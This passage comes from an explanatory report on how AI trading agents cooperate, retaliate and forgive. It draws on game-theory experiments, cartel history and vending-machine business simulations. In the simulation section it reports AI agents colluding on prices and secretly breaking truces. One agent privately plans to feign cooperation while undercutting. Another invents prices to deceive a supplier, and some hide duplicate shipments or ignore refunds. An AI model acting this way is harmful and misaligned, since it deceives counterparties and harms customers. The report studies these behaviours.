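Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with opponents that do respond, using the payoffs of the weekly trade. Each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation when δ is 0.9 or 0.75, but not when it is 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the theory closely, cooperating in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves respectively. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96%, and in the shortest matches the other players exploited it until it died out. Claude 3 Haiku, which played in only one tournament, was the most likely to cooperate again after a partner had cheated it.

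### When more memory means less cooperation

A long record should help an agent tell an accident from a habit. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, found that showing language models more of the past often reduced cooperation. They had seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025, play copies of themselves in four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 200 each, two cheats earn 100 each, and a lone cheat earns 300 while its partner earns nothing.
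- In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or pay it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and each player receives a third of it.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it also takes 2 from the other.
- In the trust game, the two players' payoffs differ, but both earn 10 if they cooperate and 4 if they both cheat.

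After each round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing, up to a limit of 500 rounds. The prompt included this probability and instructions to maximise the long-run total and reason before choosing. The minimum δ at which grim trigger sustains cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma is the same as in the weekly trade and far below 0.99, so the models had ample reason to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues varied the number of past rounds models could see from 0 to 80. When models could see none, cooperation was mostly low, as one would expect when players can't respond to each other's past choices. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices with 2 visible rounds and with 80.

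| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
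| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed above 90% whenever two or more rounds were visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell most steeply, from 92.1% to 20.6%. Most of that fall came early, between three visible rounds (85%) and five (36%).

The prisoner's dilemma is the game most like the weekly trade, and five of the seven models cooperated in all or nearly all of its rounds at every length above zero. Some of the 18 declines are also small, but the large ones reduced earnings substantially. In the trust game, Gemma's average earnings fell from 8.59 points a round to 5.19.

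### Why a long record might do this

The games contained no deliberate noise, but a language model's choices vary somewhat at random, so it occasionally defects. Liu and colleagues propose that this provokes retaliation, and that both moves then stay in the prompt for up to 80 rounds. As the prompt fills with defections, they suggest, the model continues the pattern. If each of two agents defects by accident in 1% of rounds and neither retaliates, a two-round record contains at least one defection about 4% of the time, and an 80-round record about 80% of the time.

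The models' written reasoning fits this account. With 80 rounds visible, the ratio of forward-looking words to backward-looking and cautious ones averaged 0.50 where cooperation held up and 0.34 where it declined. As the visible record grew, words about cooperation became rarer, while words about betrayal and risk remained about as common as before. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models reasoned less about future gains rather than becoming more suspicious.

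The researchers tested whether the length of the record or its content had reduced cooperation. They kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so content mattered more than length. A firm could not safely use this as a remedy, because an agent with an invented record would also trust a partner that had really cheated.

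They also retrained Mistral 7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose to between 96% and 100% in all four games, although it had seen examples from only one. However, 98% of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. It also played only against copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would still retaliate against a cheat.

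Turning off reasoning does not reliably prevent the drop in cooperation. In the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama 3.3's cooperation rate was 7% when it reasoned first and 100% when it gave only its choice. But without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's rate still fell to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemma's rate in the public goods game was 0%, compared with 53% with reasoning.

### What to keep in a partner's record

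The simplest fix would be to show the agent only the last few weeks, but a partner could exploit this. Suppose the buyer's agent sees a record of the last k weeks and overlooks a breach if it is the only one in that record. A supplier that cheats every k weeks then never faces retaliation. With a two-week record, it can cheat every second week, as it could against the lenient rules from the laboratory, and the buyer averages only 1.5 a week. With an 80-week record, the supplier gains almost nothing from cheating this way, and the buyer still averages 2.96.

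Liu and colleagues found a similar danger when they paired agents that saw 2 past rounds with agents that saw 80. The agents with the longer record defected more, while their partners kept trying to cooperate. In the trust game, two copies of Llama 4 Scout paired this way differed in cooperation by 28 percentage points.

An honest supplier will seldom have a clean record over 80 weeks. One that fails by accident in 5% of weeks averages four failures in that time, so the number of failures is more informative than whether there were any. Fewer than 1% of such suppliers would fail ten times or more, whereas a supplier with the same accident rate that also cheats every tenth week averages about 12 failures.

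The agent therefore needs a long record to judge how reliable its partner is, but only a short one to decide what to do this week. It could keep a running count of breaches and a list of those the partner has not yet made good. Once the partner made amends for a breach, the agent would remove it from the list but keep it in the count. A supplier could then not simply wait for its cheating to be forgotten, and it would not face repeated retaliation for the same late delivery.

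The record should also distinguish retaliation from breach. Suppose both agents perform only when they see no withholding by either side. After one breach they will both withhold forever, however short the record, because each week's retaliation looks like a new breach the next week. Contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by tracking each side's standing. A program could track standing and show the language model only the result. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting for future work but did not test either.

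### People playing against GPT-5.2

Copies of a model playing each other may fall into patterns that a different partner would break. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2 or each other. Each person played seven games, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheat earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Both players saw every move correctly.

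| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | once, before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% |

When people played each other and could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who played GPT-5.2, although the gap was no longer clear in the last three games. The games with GPT-5.2 and chat took place at Lancaster and the others at Birmingham, so differences between the students at the two universities could explain part of these results, but probably not a 35-point effect of chat.

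One conversation was enough, perhaps because GPT-5.2 gave people little reason to renegotiate. The model cooperated in the first round in about 90% or more of games. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the person defected first in nearly all of those games. With chat, cooperation broke down in 27% to 32% of games, and the person usually defected first.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended. Anwar and Georgalos compare this to GPT-4's refusal to forgive. Their estimates suggest that GPT-5.2 was more forgiving than this comparison implies, since tit-for-tat describes about 90% of its play without chat and grim trigger only 8%. Tit-for-tat retaliates for as long as its partner defects, and "always defect" best described 40% of the people in those games.

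When players could chat before every round, about 40% of people seemed to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2, compared with 15% who did so with another person. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy in the chat games between people. These estimates are uncertain because the strategies lead to different choices only after someone has defected, and fewer than one in six rounds with GPT-5.2 and chat followed a defection.

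Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players said with what they did. Players followed through on 94% to 98% of their statements that they would cooperate if the other side did, but on only half of their threats to punish. The paper's abstract attributes this to the human participants. But the threat figure combines both sides' messages, and people wrote only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats in those chats, so GPT-5.2 must have made most of the 108 threats that were tested by a defection. A trading partner that noticed an agent failing to carry out its threats might stop believing them.

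### A breach followed by amends

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, April 2026) tested what happens when the offender makes up for a breach. Two Gemini Pro agents acted as sellers, each choosing how much to produce. If both produce 5 units, as competition would lead them to, each earns 25. If both hold back to 3.75, each earns 28.1. If one then raises its output to 5.625, it earns 31.6 and the other earns 21.1.

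The agents had each settled on an output of 3.75 by round 5. In round 6 the researchers raised the opponent's output to 5.625, and the agent raised its own to 5. In round 7 they cut the opponent's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. The cut worked like penance, because it gave the opponent less profit than usual and the agent more.

This was a single staged breach, so it shows only that a current model can make this sequence of moves. The prompt for the study's other game included instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation, and similar instructions may have helped here. The agent also began to cheat in round 9, when it had information that the game was about to end.

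### How much depends on the prompt

Small changes in how researchers describe a game can affect agents' behaviour more than its payoffs do. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the payoffs of the weekly trade. They gave each agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, but wrote it as plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves with the prose version and in 23.0% with the bullet list.

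The researchers also varied how the prompt framed the game and presented past rounds. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, in cooperation that each kind of change produced between two copies of a model.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
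| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Chance could explain the effect of framing on Gemini and the effect of the history's format on every model except GPT-5.2. The small effects of format do not contradict *The Memory Curse*, because this audit varied how a short history was presented, not the number of rounds the agent could see.

In three of the four models, the persona had a larger effect when the model played a copy of itself than when it played fixed programs. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to a bullet list changed cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against fixed programs, but by 75 against a copy. One likely reason is that when one copy defects a little more often, the other retaliates. The switch lowered each copy's payoff by 1.48 points a round, about three quarters of the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

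*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier position paper by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), argues that a claim should be no stronger than the robustness tests behind it. By that standard, it would be wrong to call GPT-5.2 a cooperative model. It opened cooperatively in nearly every game against people but cooperated in under a quarter of moves in one of the audit's conditions. "LLM agents forgive" and "LLM agents hold grudges" are both too broad, since each study tested particular models under particular prompts.

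This sensitivity creates noise for firms. If a supplier's developers tidy up a prompt and the agent starts shipping less than was ordered, the change looks to the buyer like a deliberate change of policy. Developers could reduce the risk by having the model write its rule once as code, as researchers have done for populations of agents, and letting an ordinary program apply it.

### From small games to trade

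Researchers can use games like these to change one thing at a time, such as how many past rounds the players can see, which is hard to do in a live trading relationship. But the rules also settle much of what a trading agent must work out for itself. The players know the payoffs, see what happened and cannot leave for another partner. In a prisoner's dilemma, they must perform fully or not at all, so no move corresponds to shipping 800 of 1,000 parts.

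The games also provide little evidence of how well a model can tell an accident from cheating. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that mistakes could happen, but its opponent followed a fixed plan. In the games between people and GPT-5.2, moves always reached the other player correctly. None of these experiments asked an agent to decide whether to ship goods when it had an unpaid invoice and a bank's outage notice.

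The cooperation rates are therefore poor forecasts of how often commercial agents will keep their agreements. It is easier to check whether the causes of those rates affect a particular agent. Before deploying the agent, a firm could replay a real order history with one late delivery, vary how many weeks the agent sees and how the prompt is laid out, and count how often the agent keeps trading.

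## Price agreements: a railway cartel, pricing algorithms and AI vending machines

Competing sellers that agree to keep their prices high form a cartel. Courts won't enforce such an agreement, so only the members' own responses to breach hold it together. Cartels therefore show how well those responses work in real trade, where far more is at stake than in the laboratory. But unlike the weekly trade, a cartel benefits its members at their customers' expense.

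### How a price war can start when nobody cheated

Suppose several railways agree to carry less grain than they could, so that freight rates stay high. Each railway knows the market rate and how much grain it carries, but not how much the others carry. If the rate drops, one of them may have cheated by carrying more, or demand may have been weak that week.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel with this problem. Its members follow a fixed plan:

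1. In a normal week, each firm produces its agreed share. The market price is θ × p(Q), where p(Q) is the average price at total output Q and θ is a random demand shock that no firm sees.
2. If the price stays at or above an agreed trigger price, the next week is normal too.
3. If the price falls below the trigger, every firm produces whatever is best for its own immediate profit, given what the others produce. This price war lasts T − 1 weeks.
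4. All firms then return to the agreed output, whatever prices did during the war.

Let m be a firm's expected profit in a normal week, w its profit in a week of war, and F the chance that a normal week's price falls below the trigger. The plan is then worth

V = w/(1 − δ) + (m − w)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F).

The first term is what the firm would earn if the war never ended. The second is what the agreement adds, and it shrinks as wars become longer or more frequent.

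In Green and Porter's numerical example, F is 2.5% and T is 11. Normal trade lasts 40 weeks on average and each war lasts ten, so there is about one war a year. Suppose a firm earns 3 in a normal week and 1 in a week of war, as in the weekly trade, and δ is close to 1. It then averages 2.6 a week, and a war costs it about 16 (ten weeks at 1.6 below the average). A week of cheating that gains it 2 does not pay if it raises the chance of a war by at least 12.5 percentage points, from 2.5% to 15% or more. Because a firm could also cheat by a small amount, the firms must agree on an output at which producing slightly more would add as much to the expected cost of a war as to this week's profit.

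Under these conditions no firm cheats, and every firm can work that out, so they can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, firms could cheat without being punished.

This explains why no firm would skip the war alone, since it would lose money by producing less while the others produced more. But all the firms would be better off if they agreed to skip the war together, and nothing here explains why they wouldn't. By Farrell and Maskin's test, the threat is as open to renegotiation as grim trigger.

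Because the price is public, all members start and end the price war on the same dates, which solves one problem the two trading agents had. But the price doesn't identify a culprit. The firms in the model sell identical goods and choose only how much to produce, so they couldn't punish one member alone even if they suspected it. Two agents that can tell which of them failed don't need a punishment that hurts both.

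A cartel can also make price wars shorter or less frequent by accepting less profit in normal weeks. Green and Porter cite Porter's result that the best plan of this kind does so. Kenyan rose exporters and their buyers seem to have made a similar choice when they limited their trade in the week of the year when breach was most tempting.

### The railways of the 1880s

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model well. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. It operated before the United States banned cartels in 1890, so its members could meet openly.

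Porter tested the theory on the cartel's weekly figures for 1880 to 1886. The test rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in prices and quantities, in favour of one in which the railways also switched between collusion and price wars. Porter estimated that there was about one ten-week price war a year, which is close to the numerical example.

However, a cartel whose members really cheated could produce the same pattern. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, studied the same railways to find what caused the price wars, and considered whether members had secretly cut their rates. Ellison also tested a rival theory by Rotemberg and Saloner, in which firms can see demand. Cheating is then most tempting when demand is high, so the cartel has to lower its prices at those times to prevent it. Ellison's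 estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter's predictions. This conclusion is more cautious than Porter's, and it addresses the cause of the wars, which Porter's test had left open.

Later studies point to other causes. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) added grain prices in Chicago and New York to Porter's model and let the railways' profit margins vary with expected cycles in demand. Boats on the Great Lakes and canals also carried grain, and unusually low seasonal shipping rates help explain when the cartel was unstable. Some of what looked like punishment may therefore have been a response to competition from boats.

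*The JEC Revisited* attributes the railway cartel's breakdowns to debt. It compares the railways with the express companies of the same period, whose cartel had no breakdowns and whose members were all creditors. A firm that needs cash to pay its lenders gives less weight to future profits, so its δ is lower. The comparison covers only two cartels, so another difference between them may explain the breakdowns. Even so, a trading agent has good reason to expect less cooperation from a partner that is running out of money.

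A cartel's written records can reveal more than its prices can. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied the documents of an American bromine cartel that operated between 1885 and 1914, and confirmed that members' patience, their information and their ability to design rewards and punishments all affected whether collusion succeeded.

Some later cartels relied less on price wars. From 1991 to mid-1995, the five largest makers of citric acid each had an agreed share of sales and reported their sales monthly to an executive at one of them, Hoffmann-La Roche. A company that sold more than its share could make up for it by buying from one that had sold less than its share. These purchases are a form of the penance in the weekly trade, and they spare the members who kept to the agreement. But the system depends on honest reports, and members of such cartels sometimes hid sales.

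### Programs that taught themselves to punish

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to punish price cuts without anyone telling them to. Each program kept a table of how profitable each price had been after each recent combination of prices. It mostly charged the price that had done best and occasionally tried another at random. The programs could not communicate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price once, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to the earlier level.

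In a follow-up, the same researchers put such programs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's model, where each could see only a noisy market price. The programs again learned to collude. Low prices, whether caused by a price cut or weak demand, set off price wars that were harshest at the start and then faded.

The programs needed a very large number of rounds to learn this, so the result is limited evidence about real shops. High prices alone don't show that a program has learned to punish. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that gave no weight to future profits could still settle close to the monopoly price if they learned only from the prices they had charged. When programs also worked out what they would have earned at other prices, they charged competitive prices. No threat can deter a program that ignores the future, so the first group's high prices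 came from poor learning. The forced price cut is therefore better evidence of punishment than the price level.

Language models don't need such training. In the 2026 experiment by Yao, Chen and Zhang, two Gemini agents were restricting output within five rounds, and one of them responded to a staged breach and then forgave it. Models that can email each other can also propose a price agreement directly.

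### Price truces between AI vending machines

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, tests whether AI models can run a small business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from a vending machine. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each model's score depends only on its own final balance.

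In July 2026, Andon Labs ran the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agents used human names. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, they knew their rivals were AI models but not which model used which name.

All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

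Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, reports that Opus 5's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused GPT-5.6 Sol of manipulation but said it would not report this to management, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then lowered its own price to $2.14 as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

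The complaint had no effect. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), management answered every email with "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon" and never stepped in.

Matching the price cut was also a very weak punishment. Suppose 30 customers a day each buy one drink from the cheapest machine, and divide equally among machines that charge the same. At $2.15, each machine sells ten drinks and earns $6.50 a day. A machine that alone charges $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70. Once the others match it, each earns $6.40, only ten cents a day less than under the agreement, so the cheat's one-day gain would take 127 days to wipe out. If all three instead sold at cost for two days and then returned to $2.15, the cheat would lose $13, more than it had gained. The other two would also lose $13 each, which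 would give them a reason not to punish the cheat.

The agents went on making and breaking agreements. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 suggested dividing up the products among the machines. It also offered to end the price-cutting, but wrote in its private notes that it would look cooperative and keep undercutting its rivals on the most profitable goods. A truce offer from such an agent therefore reveals little about its plans. Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals.

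Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A rival that came to depend on those supplies would have more to lose by cutting its prices, so withdrawing the discount could have been an effective punishment, which matching rivals' prices had not been.

The table gives the number of truces each model broke across all runs, according to TechRepublic, and each model's approximate final balance, according to TechFeed.

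| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truces broken | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Final balance | $7,400 | $7,000 | $3,200 |

These figures don't show whether breaking truces earned a model more money. The model that broke the most finished a close second and the one that broke the fewest finished last, but the three also differed in how well they bought and stocked their goods. When each ran a machine alone, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619, but Opus 5 lost that lead when it had rivals. The number of truces each model broke also depends on how many it joined.

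Models have varied widely in their willingness to collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models had. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in Andon Labs' Arena games to start price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about 30 times in the September games and rejected it every time.

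GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, the other two models in those games, did not collude either. Average final balances were $10,530 for GPT-6 Sol, $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. Together they had about $26,600, compared with $17,600 in July. Because these models were newer than those in July, we can't tell from the comparison how collusion affected profits, but they clearly did not need to collude to make a profit.

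### Suppliers that cheat, deliver late or go bankrupt

The vending agents also have to deal with unreliable suppliers. They find wholesalers on the internet and order by email. Andon Labs made some of these wholesalers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after attracting a customer. A supplier that has always been reliable can go out of business. Deliveries can be late, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that some fail.

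The score is the final bank balance, so it doesn't distinguish agents that wait for a late supplier from those that complain or switch. Andon Labs observes that the most successful models get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, and says that agents need a backup plan. Neither punishing nor forgiving a bankrupt supplier can recover a delivery, but an agent that already has a second supplier can reorder the same day.

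The agents were often the dishonest party. In one solo run, a supplier refused Opus 5.5's request for a discount. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices, including $1.00 for sodas that had cost it $1.35. The new supplier matched the invented prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

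Other agents took advantage of suppliers' mistakes. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A buyer that wants a long relationship should report a duplicate shipment, since the supplier may later find the error in its own records. These agents were told to maximise a one-year balance, which gave them less reason to care about the long term.

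Dishonesty was not necessary for high profits. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 in solo runs, the highest of any model, and Andon Labs never found it lying. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also came out ahead of Opus 5, even though it gave customers $655 in refunds over six Arena runs and Opus 5 gave only $8.54. Opus 5 once reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund requests because it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

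### When keeping the agreement harms other people

In the example with 30 customers, the three machines make a combined profit of $19.50 a day at $2.15 a bottle. Customers would have kept that money if competition had pushed the price down to cost. GPT-5.6 Sol's betrayal saved them one cent a bottle. A two-day price war would have helped the three agents keep their agreement, and customers would have gone on paying the agreed price every day afterwards.

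Better records, a clear trigger, limited punishment, amends and a trusted arbitrator all make an agreement last longer, whether it is a supply contract or a cartel. Even lawful relationships can hurt outsiders, as long-term trucking deals did by thinning out the spot market. But a trucking deal also creates value for the two firms, while a price floor mostly moves money from buyers to sellers and stops some buyers from buying at all.

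Price wars among cartel members do not necessarily protect customers. In Green and Porter's model, the wars keep the cartel going. Green and Porter note that people had taken repeated price wars as a sign that collusion was failing on its own, and had sometimes argued that governments therefore had no need to act.

Competition law deliberately works against such agreements. In the United States, agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up a market can be crimes under the Sherman Act, and European Union law makes them void. Both systems also offer immunity or lower fines to members that report the cartel, which gives every member a reason to breach and to fear that another will do so first.

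An agent should therefore not uphold a price-fixing agreement, and it owes the other members no amends for leaving one. But it should not leave by secretly undercutting them. An agent that agrees to a floor of $2.15 and then charges $2.14 has still agreed to fix prices, and its principal may still be liable. An agent should refuse to join such an agreement. If it has already joined, it should tell the other members that it is withdrawing, set its prices independently and tell its principal what happened, because the principal may need a lawyer quickly.

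Agents need to avoid price-fixing as well as recognise the legal problem. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later made similar proposals anyway. An agent's rule against price-fixing also has to cover agreements that don't mention a price. Opus 5 suggested dividing up the products, which would have given each machine a small monopoly.

Instructions from the principal can help, but they need careful wording. In ContractSim, telling agents not to breach first greatly reduced breaches of lawful supply contracts. An agent that applied the same instruction to the vending machines' price floor would never be the first to break the cartel's agreement. TechRepublic recommends adding an explicit ban on coordinating prices with competitors.

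Such a ban would not cover all collusion, because Calvano's programs colluded without exchanging messages. Under American law, matching prices are generally illegal only if there is some form of agreement, so the legal position of such programs is less clear than that of agents that negotiate by email. Customers pay the higher price in either case. A firm could test its agent for this behaviour as the researchers did, by simulating a single price cut by a rival and checking whether the agent starts a short price war and then returns to the old price.

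## Markets of many AI agents: reputation, exclusion and return

A buyer with a single supplier can punish a breach by withholding its trade. That threat is weaker in a market with many buyers, because a supplier that cheats one buyer can sell to another that may not know about the breach. Other buyers therefore need to learn of it.

News of a breach does not always have to reach the market to deter cheating. If nobody performs for an offender once its breach is known, the calculation is the same as for a buyer that withdraws a share of its orders. At a δ of 0.9, an 11% chance that the market learns of each breach is enough, while at 0.5 the market must learn of every breach.

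### How one error can stop a whole market

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that traders can punish a cheat even if they cannot recognise each other or pass on news. Each trader performs until somebody cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. The original offender also keeps cheating, so the punishment spreads from trader to trader.

Suppose 20 agents pair off at random each week. After one breach, two agents, the cheat and its victim, have stopped performing. Over the next four weeks the number rises to roughly 4, 7, 12 and 17. The prospect of soon having nobody left to exploit is meant to deter the first cheat. But for several weeks it mostly meets agents that still perform, so deterrence needs a discount factor δ of about 0.84, compared with 1/2 for a pair using grim trigger.

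An accident spreads in the same way. If each agent's move goes wrong 1% of the time, the first error among 20 agents comes after five or six weeks on average, and a few weeks later all ten trades have stopped. A single pair using grim trigger would last about 50 weeks before its first error, and the breakdown would affect no other agents. Kandori recognised that a little noise would destroy cooperation. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that such a market can recover if everyone resumes cooperating on the same public signal.

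Ostracism does less damage because the other traders shun only the offender and keep trading with each other. But they need to know who the offender is, and usually only the victim can tell them.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

Ali and Miller (2016) found in *Ostracism and Forgiveness* that permanent exclusion gives victims a reason not to report cheating. A simplified example shows why. Firms A, B and C trade in pairs at different times of the week, and each learns about the others' dealings only from its partners. A trade of size s earns each firm s, and a firm that cheats gains a further s². The weekly discount factor δ is 1/2, so all future weeks together count as much as this one.

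1. Two firms on their own can sustain trades up to size 1, because cheating gains s² and loses future trade worth s.
2. If both other firms would exclude a cheat forever, it would lose 2s. That seems to allow trades of size 2.
3. Now suppose A cheats B, and B next meets C, which has heard nothing. If B reports the breach, A is gone for good. B and C have only each other left, so they must cut their trades to size 1. B earns 1 this week and 1 from all later weeks, a total of 2.
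4. If B says nothing and cheats C on a trade of size 2, it earns 2 + 4 = 6 at once. That is better for B even if it never trades again.
5. B will report only if s + s² ≤ 2, so trades can be no larger than 1. Two firms could have managed that without any ostracism.

Ali and Miller prove more generally that under permanent ostracism, no pair can cooperate more than it could have done alone. Temporary exclusion can support more cooperation, because a victim who expects to trade with the offender again has more to lose by cheating someone else.

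In the example, suppose A loses two thirds of the value of its future trade when it is excluded, while a firm that hides a breach to cheat a third firm loses all of its future trade. Trades of size 4/3 are now possible. A would gain 16/9 by cheating and lose two thirds of 8/3, which is also 16/9. B would gain 16/9 by cheating C, but if it reports A, it keeps future trade worth 16/9, half of which comes after A's return. A longer exclusion would deter A more, but B would then have less future trade to lose by cheating C.

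Trading agents could avoid part of this problem if a bank or carrier automatically reported failed payments and deliveries, so that B could not hide them from C.

### Language models with changing partners

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. They used the same four games as *The Memory Curse*, and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The models played each other in all combinations, under four kinds of arrangement:

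- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them, under a published plan that depends on who else has delegated.
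- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on what each one does.

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a plan and the players voted. The table scales payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After switching |
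|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.321 | – |
| New partners, with fuller records | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, and cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that players with full enough records can sustain cooperation despite such changes, but in practice the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Fuller records should help a player tell a cheat from an agent that had punished a cheat, but they did not raise cooperation. The drop from 0.321 to 0.227 may be due to chance, because results varied widely between games.

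Contracts and mediation scored high in tests where the payments and the mediator's moves were automatic, free and never wrong, so nobody could breach them. Real trade seldom meets those conditions. Repetition still reached 0.992 without them once the weaker models had dropped out.

Reports of an agent's past conduct may work better in words. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which one agent gives up c so that another receives a larger benefit b. The same two agents never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour. If everyone helps only those who have always helped others, an agent that gives now receives b in its next turn as recipient. Helping is then worthwhile when δ ≥ c/b, provided that others learn what the agent did.

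Without any news, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could post a public comment on each donor, the rate rose to between 60% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from 0% to 100%. The agents helped a persistent defector less as complaints about it built up. In most cases, they did better than a pair of attackers that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

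Several differences could explain why these agents did so much better than those in *CoopEval*. Each model played only with copies of itself, and δ was 0.99 instead of 0.8. The comments included a judgement as well as a fact. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed beforehand what the numbers meant. Victims also did not face the conflict that Ali and Miller describe, because they lost no future trade by exposing a donor they would never meet again.

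### Selection when moves go wrong

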